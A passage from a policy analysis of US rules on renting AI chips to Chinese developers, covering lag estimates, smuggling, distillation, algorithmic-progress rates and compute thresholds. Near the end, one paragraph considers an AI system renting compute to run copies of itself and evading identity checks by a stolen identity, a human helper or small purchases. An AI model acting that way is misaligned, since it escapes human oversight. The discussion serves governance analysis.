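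Megaspeed, the provider in Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States. Commerce began looking into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported by the Associated Press. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Megaspeed's filings show that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. These figures fit a company that bought many servers and rented them out, but they do not show that any chips went to China. US authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

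We also only partly know what the tenants did with the chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained parts of their newest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to people familiar with the work who spoke to the Financial Times (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*). DeepSeek was an exception because it had bought enough Nvidia chips before the bans to keep training in China.

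### How much of China's computing is rented?

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total available to Chinese companies at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One analyst reached roughly this number by counting chips, and another by working backwards from the compute Chinese models need. They trusted the estimate only to within a factor of ten, partly because they knew so little about renting.

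In April, ChinaTalk estimated the rented share at more than a third. In November, its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. The lower estimate does not mean that renting had declined, since data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. ChinaTalk also estimates that rented chips provide a third (roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents) of the computing that Chinese developers can use for frontier training, because they are in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips.

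The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates a similar share. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports IFP's estimate of 1 million rented H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million. Before the new rule, IFP expected these figures to rise to 2.8 million and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. These estimates are very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million, with the low end more likely.

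### How far behind would a capped rival be?

Suppose a rival has no chips of its own and rents just under the US threshold at a single site, which allows about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year. Suppose also that the largest training run stands at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, and that the largest run grows fivefold each year. A year earlier it was 10^26 FLOP, and two years earlier 2 × 10^25. The leaders therefore passed the rival's level about two and a half years ago. In general:

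lag in years = log(leader's run ÷ rival's run) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Here the lag is log 53 ÷ log 5, or 2.5 years. Recent growth has been a little slower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. Grok 4, which xAI released 28 months later, took about 24 times as much, so training compute grew roughly fourfold a year. If growth has continued at that rate since Grok 4, the largest run was already about 3 × 10^27 FLOP when the US rule took effect, and the lag was just over four years.

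The lag grows by one year every year at any steady growth rate, because the cap stays fixed while the leaders advance. A slower rate makes the starting lag longer, because the leaders would have passed the rival's level earlier.

This calculation compares amounts of computing. The gap in what the models can do is smaller, because the rival trains with today's algorithms, while the leaders used older ones when their runs were that size. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every nine months (the image-recognition rate from earlier), that need falls by a factor of 2.52 a year. The leaders' combined progress from more computing and better algorithms is then 5 × 2.52, or 12.6-fold a year. The last column of the table uses 12.6 instead of 5 in the formula.

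| Years from the start | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of the rival's yearly total | Lag in computing | Lag in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 53 | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 263 | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1,320 | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10^28 | 6,580 | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |

A fixed cap would therefore work very well for keeping a rival behind the frontier if it limited all the computing the rival could use. The calculation assumes that the rival uses one site, has no chips of its own and gets as much from each operation as the leaders do. It also assumes that the rival spends the whole year's computing on one run, which is generous to the rival because developers also need computing for experiments and for their users.

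### Several sites

The threshold applies separately to each unconnected data centre a company rents from. By renting from ten, the rival would have 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, and its lag in computing would fall from 2.5 years to about one. But it could use all of that computing to train a larger model only if it could combine the ten sites in one training run, which nobody has shown to be practical at this scale over ordinary connections. Otherwise, the rival could use the ten small clusters for experiments and for serving customers, but its largest model would still be 2.5 years behind.

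Extra computing reduces the lag slowly because the frontier grows so fast. Doubling the rival's total computing cuts the lag by about five months, and cutting it by a full year takes five times the original total. Each cut happens only once, so to stop the lag from growing again, the rival would need five times as many sites each year as the year before.

Replacing the present rentals this way would be a huge undertaking, since matching the 1.2 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate would take about 1,600 separate rentals just below the threshold. The existing business is also easy to find, because three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants.

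A company is more likely to hide a large rental behind an intermediary. A consultant quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* thinks middlemen may be able to lease computing in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The rule covers these arrangements if the seller knows about them, so whether they work depends on how well providers trace their customers.

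The exemption for recommender systems could matter even more. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepts broad claims that these chips are used only to rank videos, much of the largest block of rented computing could be exempt from the rule.

### Smuggled and licensed chips

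Chinese developers as a group have many chips of their own. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is Epoch's allowance for undetected smuggling. Courts have tested little of this evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, US authorities have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration.

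At 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100s could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 22 days. No single developer has them all, and many are probably in small clusters. But a company with 40,000 in one place could finish the same run in a year. It would then have no lag in the calculation above, so the cap would do little to hold it back.

Smuggled chips have become expensive. An Nvidia B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). A price more than four times as high suggests smugglers were not meeting demand even before BIS restricted renting.

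China has legally imported fewer chips than US policy would allow. BIS began to consider sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, but China has effectively blocked the imports to protect its own chipmakers. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* reports that US officials called the number of chips shipped "trivial" in July. China could relax its policy quickly if developers ran short of chips, and companies reportedly hold many H200s in Hong Kong. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the American computing that Chinese companies use abroad.

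The rule can therefore remove part of China's computing power, but it can't cap the total. On IFP's forecast, China would have about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 without any rentals, instead of 8.8 million with them. Assuming steady growth, it would reach 6 million about seven or eight months earlier with rentals. So losing every rental would delay the country by less than a year, although it might set back a developer with no other chips by several years.

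ChinaTalk's own model gives a comparable answer. It counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips and measures how much later China's computing reaches a given level. By the end of 2028, each 10% of rented computing that the rule stops adds a little over a month of delay, so a six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require stopping about half. Uncertainty over how much the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in the model's results.

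The burden is lighter for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other businesses that make money. Moonshot and Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, have less of both. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down.

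Such statements support the view that rentals mattered, but they don't measure how much. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and was already late by the 26th, a week after the rule took effect, so the rule alone can hardly explain the original delay. Nvidia had already begun restricting new leases, and American developers were making it harder to learn from their models.

### Chips made in China

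A rival that loses access to rented chips can try to make its own. Chinese suppliers expected to deliver up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about 1.6 million from Huawei. About 1 million of the total would be made overseas. Demand was well over 5 million. Most of these chips are much slower than Nvidia's, so the counts overstate how much computing power they provide. The Hudson Institute cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

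Even under deliberately optimistic assumptions about Huawei, including that it makes 4 million chips in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations found that its output of computing power would fall relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Huawei's production would grow more slowly than Nvidia's. If the goal is to keep a rival behind the frontier, this comparison matters more than the number of chips Huawei makes.

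Memory is one of the main constraints on China's supply of AI chips. These chips need stacks of very fast memory next to the processor, and only about a fifth of the Chinese company CXMT's output of one such type is usable. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot make the most advanced processors, largely because export controls keep it from buying the best chipmaking tools. The November rule also tightened checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. According to ChinaTalk, two of these manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung, have paused some shipments, so overseas supply may shrink too.

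UBS, a bank, thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But that share would rise if foreign chips stopped arriving, even if China built no new factories. IFP's forecast, made before the rule, had American designs providing about 65% of China's computing in 2027. That leaves about 3 million H100-equivalents from Chinese designs, slightly more than the 2.8 million from rentals. Chinese chipmakers would have to roughly double their contribution to make up for the loss of every rental.

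### Learning from the leader's models

The remaining assumption was that the rival gets as much from each computing operation as the leaders do. One way it can get more is distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The rival sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It gets more from each operation because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the computing that made those answers good.

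Rules about renting chips do not directly affect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The developer sends questions to a hosted model, and these can look like ordinary customers' requests to the model's operator. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credited changes to the model's design.

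Distillation still needs a capable model to start from. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, distinguishes pretraining, which builds a model's general abilities and takes most of the computing, from post-training, which refines it for particular tasks. He expects the crackdown on distillation to slow post-training first, and limits on renting chips to hurt the pretraining of new flagship models more. A developer also needs chips to serve a distilled model to millions of users.

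Distillation is only one benefit of following closely. A follower can also read about methods the leaders have tested, hire people who know those methods and skip experiments that failed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If that is right, following closely helps China as much, or nearly as much, as all its rented chips do.

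### The measured gap in 2026

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates for most of 2026 stayed close to that average, including IFP's of six and a half months. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

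Other measures made the gap look much smaller. In March the best American model was only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. A lead of that size means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web (2026) describes the gap as less than 3%, but that percentage means little because Arena's scores have no natural zero. Users comparing answers to everyday questions may notice little difference between models that are far apart on difficult research or long programming tasks. A government worried about military or economic advantage should probably care more about those harder tasks.

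IFP estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much computing for training as Chinese developers. The lag formula turns that advantage into 21 months of computing, or 13 months of capability once better algorithms are included. The 13-month figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for a China that could not follow closely. The agreement is partly luck, since the rate of algorithmic progress comes from image recognition and a country's total computing is not the size of its largest training run. Still, it suggests that a 16-fold advantage is compatible with a gap of only six months, with Chinese developers making up the difference by learning from the leaders.

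### Cut off access or watch it?

Representative John Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, says American chips in foreign data centres are fuelling China's ambitions in AI. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through gaps in export controls and through distillation, and that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it would benefit from the policy. The upper half of its range would also be hard to reach with rental controls alone, because on the estimates above they would add less than a year to a gap of about seven months.

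There is still fairly good evidence that rentals helped. They provide at least a fifth of China's computing power and a larger share of the computing power suitable for frontier training. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled the chips. Some of the demand for rentals was for serving users, as in Moonshot's European talks, but this also frees a developer's other chips for training.

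Egan and Heim agreed in 2023 that this access was a problem, but opposed a blanket ban. They feared that American cloud and chip companies would lose customers while China concentrated on its own industry or found computing elsewhere. They also thought that developers who could easily rent American chips would stay dependent on Nvidia's software. Instead, they suggested restricting access to large amounts of computing for companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. ByteDance was not on that list at the time of the Aolani deal, so this restriction would not have stopped the deal.

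A government can in principle monitor rented access, but for three years the United States mostly did not. It had no general reporting requirement for foreign providers, so outside analysts had only estimates, which differed by a factor of 13. Monitoring would have required the identity checks that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never completed, and a way to extend them to companies in Johor and Osaka.

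There is much better evidence that access can be withdrawn. In early November 2026, Oracle pulled out of a deal that would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years, after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. Moonshot dropped a $150 million contract for B300s in Indonesia after BIS issued its rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay about half of the price in advance, compared with a usual 15%. The industry plainly regarded a cut-off as possible, since high advance payments protect providers against a future ban and Datasection's contracts let it leave if US rules change.

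Withdrawing cloud access affects only future work, though. A Chinese developer that has finished training a model in Malaysia keeps the model when it loses access to the chips. This matters less when the goal is to keep a rival behind the frontier, because an existing model loses its value as the leaders advance.

Some evidence supports the fear that a ban would speed up China's chip industry. Alibaba says it will increasingly train its models on chips from its own subsidiary, and analysts expect Tencent to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027. DeepSeek, which relied least on renting, adapted its software to Huawei's chips early, with a team of Huawei engineers in its offices. That fits Egan and Heim's point about dependence on Nvidia, but one company is weak evidence, and DeepSeek had other reasons, including government pressure to use local chips.

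However, China was already pursuing self-sufficiency while renting was legal. It ordered companies to look for alternatives to Nvidia, kept out the H200 and planned a 2 trillion yuan programme of data centres in which local suppliers would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. The Institute for Progress argues that American chips therefore add to China's total instead of displacing Chinese ones. This is persuasive for the next year or two, while Chinese factories cannot meet existing demand and more orders will not give them better tools. Over a longer period, guaranteed customers and higher prices could pay for new Chinese factories and better software, and a ban might then reduce American influence.

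The American position is likely to weaken in any case if Chinese chips improve. Supporters of a ban can argue for restricting rentals now, while Chinese developers have few substitutes. Supporters of monitored access can answer that a threat to withdraw the chips is useful only if Chinese developers are still renting them. The rule allows either approach. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and has not said how it will decide them. It could refuse most large rentals, or approve them on condition that providers report who uses the chips, how much and for what.

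## Keeping a fixed level of capability from being trained

A cap on rented chips can delay a dangerous capability but can't prevent it permanently. Every year, better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and a cap does little to slow that. The length of the delay depends mainly on how fast the requirement falls, and published estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year. The cap only delays actors who must train the model themselves, not those who can download a suitable one.

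### How long a cap holds

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C0 FLOP today, and that better methods divide this requirement by r each year. After t years the requirement is:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

An actor that can use at most K FLOP a year can afford the training once C(t) has fallen to K, which takes:

t = ln(C0 / K) / ln(r) years

For example, let C0 be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, and let K be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a company can perform in a year just below the US rental threshold. The requirement then has to fall by a factor of about 53.

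An actor that starts training as soon as the requirement reaches K still needs a full year to finish. It can finish slightly earlier by waiting for better methods and then training for a shorter time. The run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln(r) years, and the last column of the table uses this length.

| Yearly gain (r) | Requirement falls to K after | Earliest finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.6 years | 4.6 years |
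| 6× | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 10× | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 16× | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |

The same cap works much better for keeping a rival behind the frontier, because the rival falls further behind every year as long as the leaders' training runs keep growing.

Tightening the cap adds less delay than one might expect. Cutting K to a tenth of its level, or about 76 H100s, adds ln(10)/ln(r) years. That is 2.1 years when r is 3× a year, 1.3 years at 6× and about seven months at 60×. To gain the same amount of time again, the government has to cut the cap by another factor of ten.

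A cap does block the other routes to a more capable model, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.5× a year and spending on hardware about 2.5×, and uses a conservative 3× for better algorithms. Multiplied together, these give about 11× a year. An actor that started at K and grew at this rate would reach the level in the example after 1.6 years, compared with 3.6 years under the cap, so the cap adds about two years. If algorithms improve 6× a year instead, the cap adds only about 11 months.

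### Where the rates come from

The lowest rate in the table, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists similar figures, including Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's guess of about 4×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6× a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, and assumed that:

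capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of the methods behind it. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k. Using the k from Llama 2 gives about 4× a year, using the k from Llama 3.1 gives about 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×.

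The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the paper tracks the smallest training run that had reached that score at each date between 2023 and 2025. The size of that run fell by a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×. The paper's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

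Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI estimates how much less computing developers need to catch up to a capability that somebody has already achieved. Ho and colleagues aim to isolate the effect of better methods, so their main estimate leaves out models known to be distilled from stronger ones. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, and they also know that the capability is achievable.

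The catch-up rate matters more for a fixed-capability goal, because the worry is about followers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example of how much computing distillation can save. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% of the computing. Distillation does not help a developer go beyond the best existing model, but it can help a follower reach a capability that existing models already have.

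There are good reasons to doubt the highest figures. Developers may have trained recent models with popular tests in mind, which raises scores more than ability. Many newer models also use much more computing to answer a question, so they reach a given score with a smaller training run but cost more to use.

The estimates can also depend on a few unusual models. At one score level, MIRI's method gave a decline of almost 30,000× a year. In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the results relied on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. When the author repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, which makes the median easier to defend.

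Comparisons of individual models also give very different estimates of how fast the training computing needed for a given capability falls. The same analysis notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training computing, which is equivalent to roughly 40× a year. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same amount of computing about five years earlier, and gets 2× to 5× a year.

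Epoch AI's review of all these estimates, which is more recent than MIRI's analysis, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, after allowing for improvements in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range of 2× to 6×. A figure of around 10× seems reasonable for catching up, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

An actor under a cap might progress more slowly than this. In experiments described by Epoch AI, switching from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the computing needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If new methods generally save more in larger runs, leaders benefit from them more than an actor with 758 H100s does. But these experiments were billions of times smaller than a frontier run, so the pattern may not continue.

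The choice of C0 matters as much as the rate. When MIRI's data include Grok 4, it is the first model to score at least 65 on the index, in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 less than three months later, after a training run of an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total training compute, and 758 H100s could complete the run in about five months. By this measure, the capability in the worked example could be trained within the cap almost immediately.

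Methods did not improve a hundredfold in those three months. Grok 4 probably took far more computing than its score required, since GPT-5 performed about as well a month later with roughly a fifth as much. A test score is also not the same as a dangerous capability. Still, the comparison shows that C0 should be the least computing anybody needs to reach the capability, but a government usually knows only how much the first developer used.

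### The leaders' head start

If a cap only delays a capability, its value depends on what people do during the delay. Pilz and colleagues make the fullest argument that the delay is useful. The biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, so they are likely to discover most of the dangerous ones before anyone else. Pilz and colleagues' model of the access and performance effects adapts one that Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) built for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

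The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone has access to better methods. When Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, the leaders' advantage grows. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and the cost of a leading model rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's design in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design. Secrecy also matters for a fixed-capability goal, because it lowers r for outsiders until the methods leak or others find them.

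Pilz and colleagues accept that none of this stops the capability from spreading, but they argue that the leaders' head start gives society time to prepare. Developers can test their newest models for dangerous capabilities and tell governments what they find. Governments can then restrict other things an attacker needs, such as by controlling laboratory equipment and requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Leaders can also use their stronger models for defence. Even if those models have stopped improving, leaders can run many more copies than an attacker can.

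On this view, a cap on renting is worth having even though it eventually fails, because it lengthens the head start. If requirements fall by 10× a year, governments in the worked example have about two and a half years before a capped company has the model. That might be long enough for countries that want screening of DNA orders to introduce it.

The argument has several weak points, some of which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. A developer may not notice a dangerous capability until many people are using the model, and by then part of the head start is gone. Leading companies may not build defences unless governments pay for them. Some defences would be intrusive, since protecting people from manipulation by AI might mean monitoring their private messages. The head start is also much shorter against a state or a rich company than against an individual.

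If a capability heavily favours attackers, preparation may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues think governments might then have to restrict its spread directly, but they warn that full control "may remain an elusive goal".

The cap also doesn't restrict small groups outside the countries it covers. They can use as much computing as they can afford, and the price of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the computing needed for the same capability falls by 6× a year and rental prices stay the same, training an equally capable model would cost $19 million after two years and $540,000 after four. With cheaper chips, the cost would fall to these levels sooner.

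### Lowering the threshold every year

As methods improve, a government could try to keep its threshold matched to a fixed capability, but it would have to divide the threshold by r every year. The table starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and shows how many H100s, running for a full year at 40% utilisation, would reach the threshold.

| Years from the start | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
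| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 13,300 | 6,700 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 4,400 | 1,100 | 160 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 185 | 10 |
| 4 | 490 | 31 | less than 1 |
| 5 | 165 | 5 | less than 1 |

If the threshold falls by a factor of six each year, after three years it would correspond to about $3.2 million of rented computing, which many companies and some universities can afford. After five years, a customer would cross it by renting a single eight-chip server for a year.

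Published counts cover models rather than cloud customers, but they roughly show how quickly a threshold's coverage grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports four notable models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23. Its median forecasts for the end of 2026 are two models above 10^27, 24 above 10^26 and 77 above 10^25.

These counts leave out many smaller models because they include only notable ones, such as those that are widely cited, widely used or expensive to train. For 2020, the narrower count has two models above 10^23 FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* has 11. That total had grown to 81 by 2024.

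A moderate cut in the threshold would be manageable if it affected only developers of notable models. In the forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and 20 to 24 fall within a factor of about 30. At that rate, each tenfold cut in the threshold adds about 15 models a year, few enough for a regulator to examine each one.

Most of the extra work would come from other customers. A threshold on total computing also covers customers that wouldn't appear in a count of trained models, such as a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot, a film studio that generates images, or a laboratory that simulates new materials. Providers could try to exclude them by classifying their workloads, but false alarms would increase as the number of customers grew.

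Ordinary customers are also using more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Suppose a company rents 40 H100s today, a thousandth of the starting threshold, and its use grows at the same rate. If the threshold falls by 6× a year, the company will cross it in about two and a half years, even if it keeps doing the same kind of work.

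Screening stops being selective when nearly everyone it flags is an ordinary customer. If the threshold falls 6× a year, this probably happens in the third or fourth year, as the threshold drops from 1,100 H100s to 31. At 16× a year, it would happen in the second year. A regulator can look closely at 20 large customers, but with thousands it would have to rely on routine checks of names and documents, which a carefully prepared shell company can pass. The checks would then cost far more in total and catch a smaller share of the people they were meant to catch.

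Leaving the threshold alone only postpones the problem. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warns that such a threshold could within a few years become difficult to operate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* suggests that governments could hire more staff and ask less of the developers of lower-risk models, or exempt some models.

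A government could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. The regulator's workload would then stay roughly constant, at about 15 models a year if the threshold were one tenth of the largest run. But this would be a mistake if the goal is to keep a fixed level of capability from being trained, because the threshold would rise while the computing needed for the dangerous capability fell.

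Changing a threshold often also requires a suitable legal procedure. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP and lets the European Commission change that figure without a full vote in Parliament. They recommend a large safety margin because tests of AI capability are still imprecise. A margin makes it less likely that a dangerous run falls below the threshold, but it also means the rule covers ordinary customers sooner. With a tenfold margin and a decline of 6× a year, the threshold would fall to about 19 H100s after three years instead of 185.

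### Large runs by any developer

Selective screening is easiest when the danger comes from the largest training runs, since few developers can afford them. The risk of losing control of an AI system is usually assumed to come from these runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on hardware and access that would block any training run above a threshold, whoever conducts it.

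The limit is based on the amount of computing used in training because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. It also takes effect before the model exists. Computing is still a crude measure, since the size of a training run is a good guide to how capable the model will be but a very poor one to whether its developer can control it.

A rule based on nationality does not keep a fixed level of capability from being trained. The largest known training runs belong to American companies such as xAI, OpenAI and Google, which the US remote-access rule does not restrict. Any of them could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway to train the most capable model yet, and the provider would not need a licence under § 744.24. Leaving these companies unrestricted makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but not if the worry is that nobody knows how to control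 such a model.

Checks on cloud customers would also miss many of the largest runs, because leading developers often use their own data centres. xAI trained Grok 4 that way, so no cloud provider could have identified it as a customer or examined its bill. Egan and Heim suggest treating a company with enough computing power of its own as a compute provider, so that it would have to keep the same records as a cloud company. The rules would then formally cover these runs, but the company would be reporting on itself. A regulator would need to check the reports against other evidence, such as chipmakers' sales records, electricity use or its own inspections.

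When a developer rents chips, reports from its cloud provider could give a government earlier warning of a large training run. Outsiders often learn about such a run only after the developer releases the model. Epoch AI, for example, searched public test results for unusually high scores to find models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by lesser-known developers. A provider knows about a large order before training starts, so it could report the customer, the number of chips and the expected dates. The government could then ask the developer about its safety plans while there was still time to change them.

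Egan and Heim also think the provider is well placed to enforce future safety rules. If a law required certain tests before any run above a threshold, the provider could withhold the chips until the developer showed that it had done them. A government could also use the provider's records to check whether developers were keeping voluntary promises. For this to work, the duty to report has to cover domestic customers. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so the reports would have left out an American developer training in an American cloud.

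Egan and Heim mention that identity checks could also be used to stop an AI system from renting computing power for itself, perhaps to run copies of its own program. A provider that deals only with verified legal entities would be harder for such a system to use. The system might still get access with a stolen identity or a human helper. It might also need only a few chips at a time, in which case a scheme that checks only very large customers would not cover it.

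Governments or developers might decide to stop large training runs until they know how to control the resulting models. Pilz and colleagues think a coordinated pause is likely to work only while few actors can train models at the dangerous level. Suppose the leaders stop at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the computing needed to reach the same capability falls by 6× a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing can match their last models after about 1.3 years, even if its budget never grows. At 10× a year, it takes one year. A long pause would therefore need a limit that applied to every developer and fell every year, and regulators would have to check more and more ordinary customers to enforce it.

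## Small fine-tuning and inference runs

A person who wants to misuse AI can usually start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning or running that model on a few rented chips would look ordinary to a cloud provider, and both are far below the threshold in the US remote-access rule and the reporting thresholds governments have considered.

### What a small run costs

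The approximation of six operations per parameter for each token works for fine-tuning as well as for training from scratch. Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 long books. The computing needed is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 30 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $60 at $2 per chip-hour. Grok 4's training run used about twelve million times as much compute. A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H100s without crossing the US threshold, enough to finish the job in a little over two minutes.

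A single H100 doesn't have enough memory for a model of this size, so the customer would more likely rent a server with eight of them for about four hours. The price stays about the same. The table compares this job with some larger ones.

| Job | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 30 | $60 |
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 300 | $600 |
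| Fine-tuning 1 trillion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^21 | 4,200 | $8,400 |
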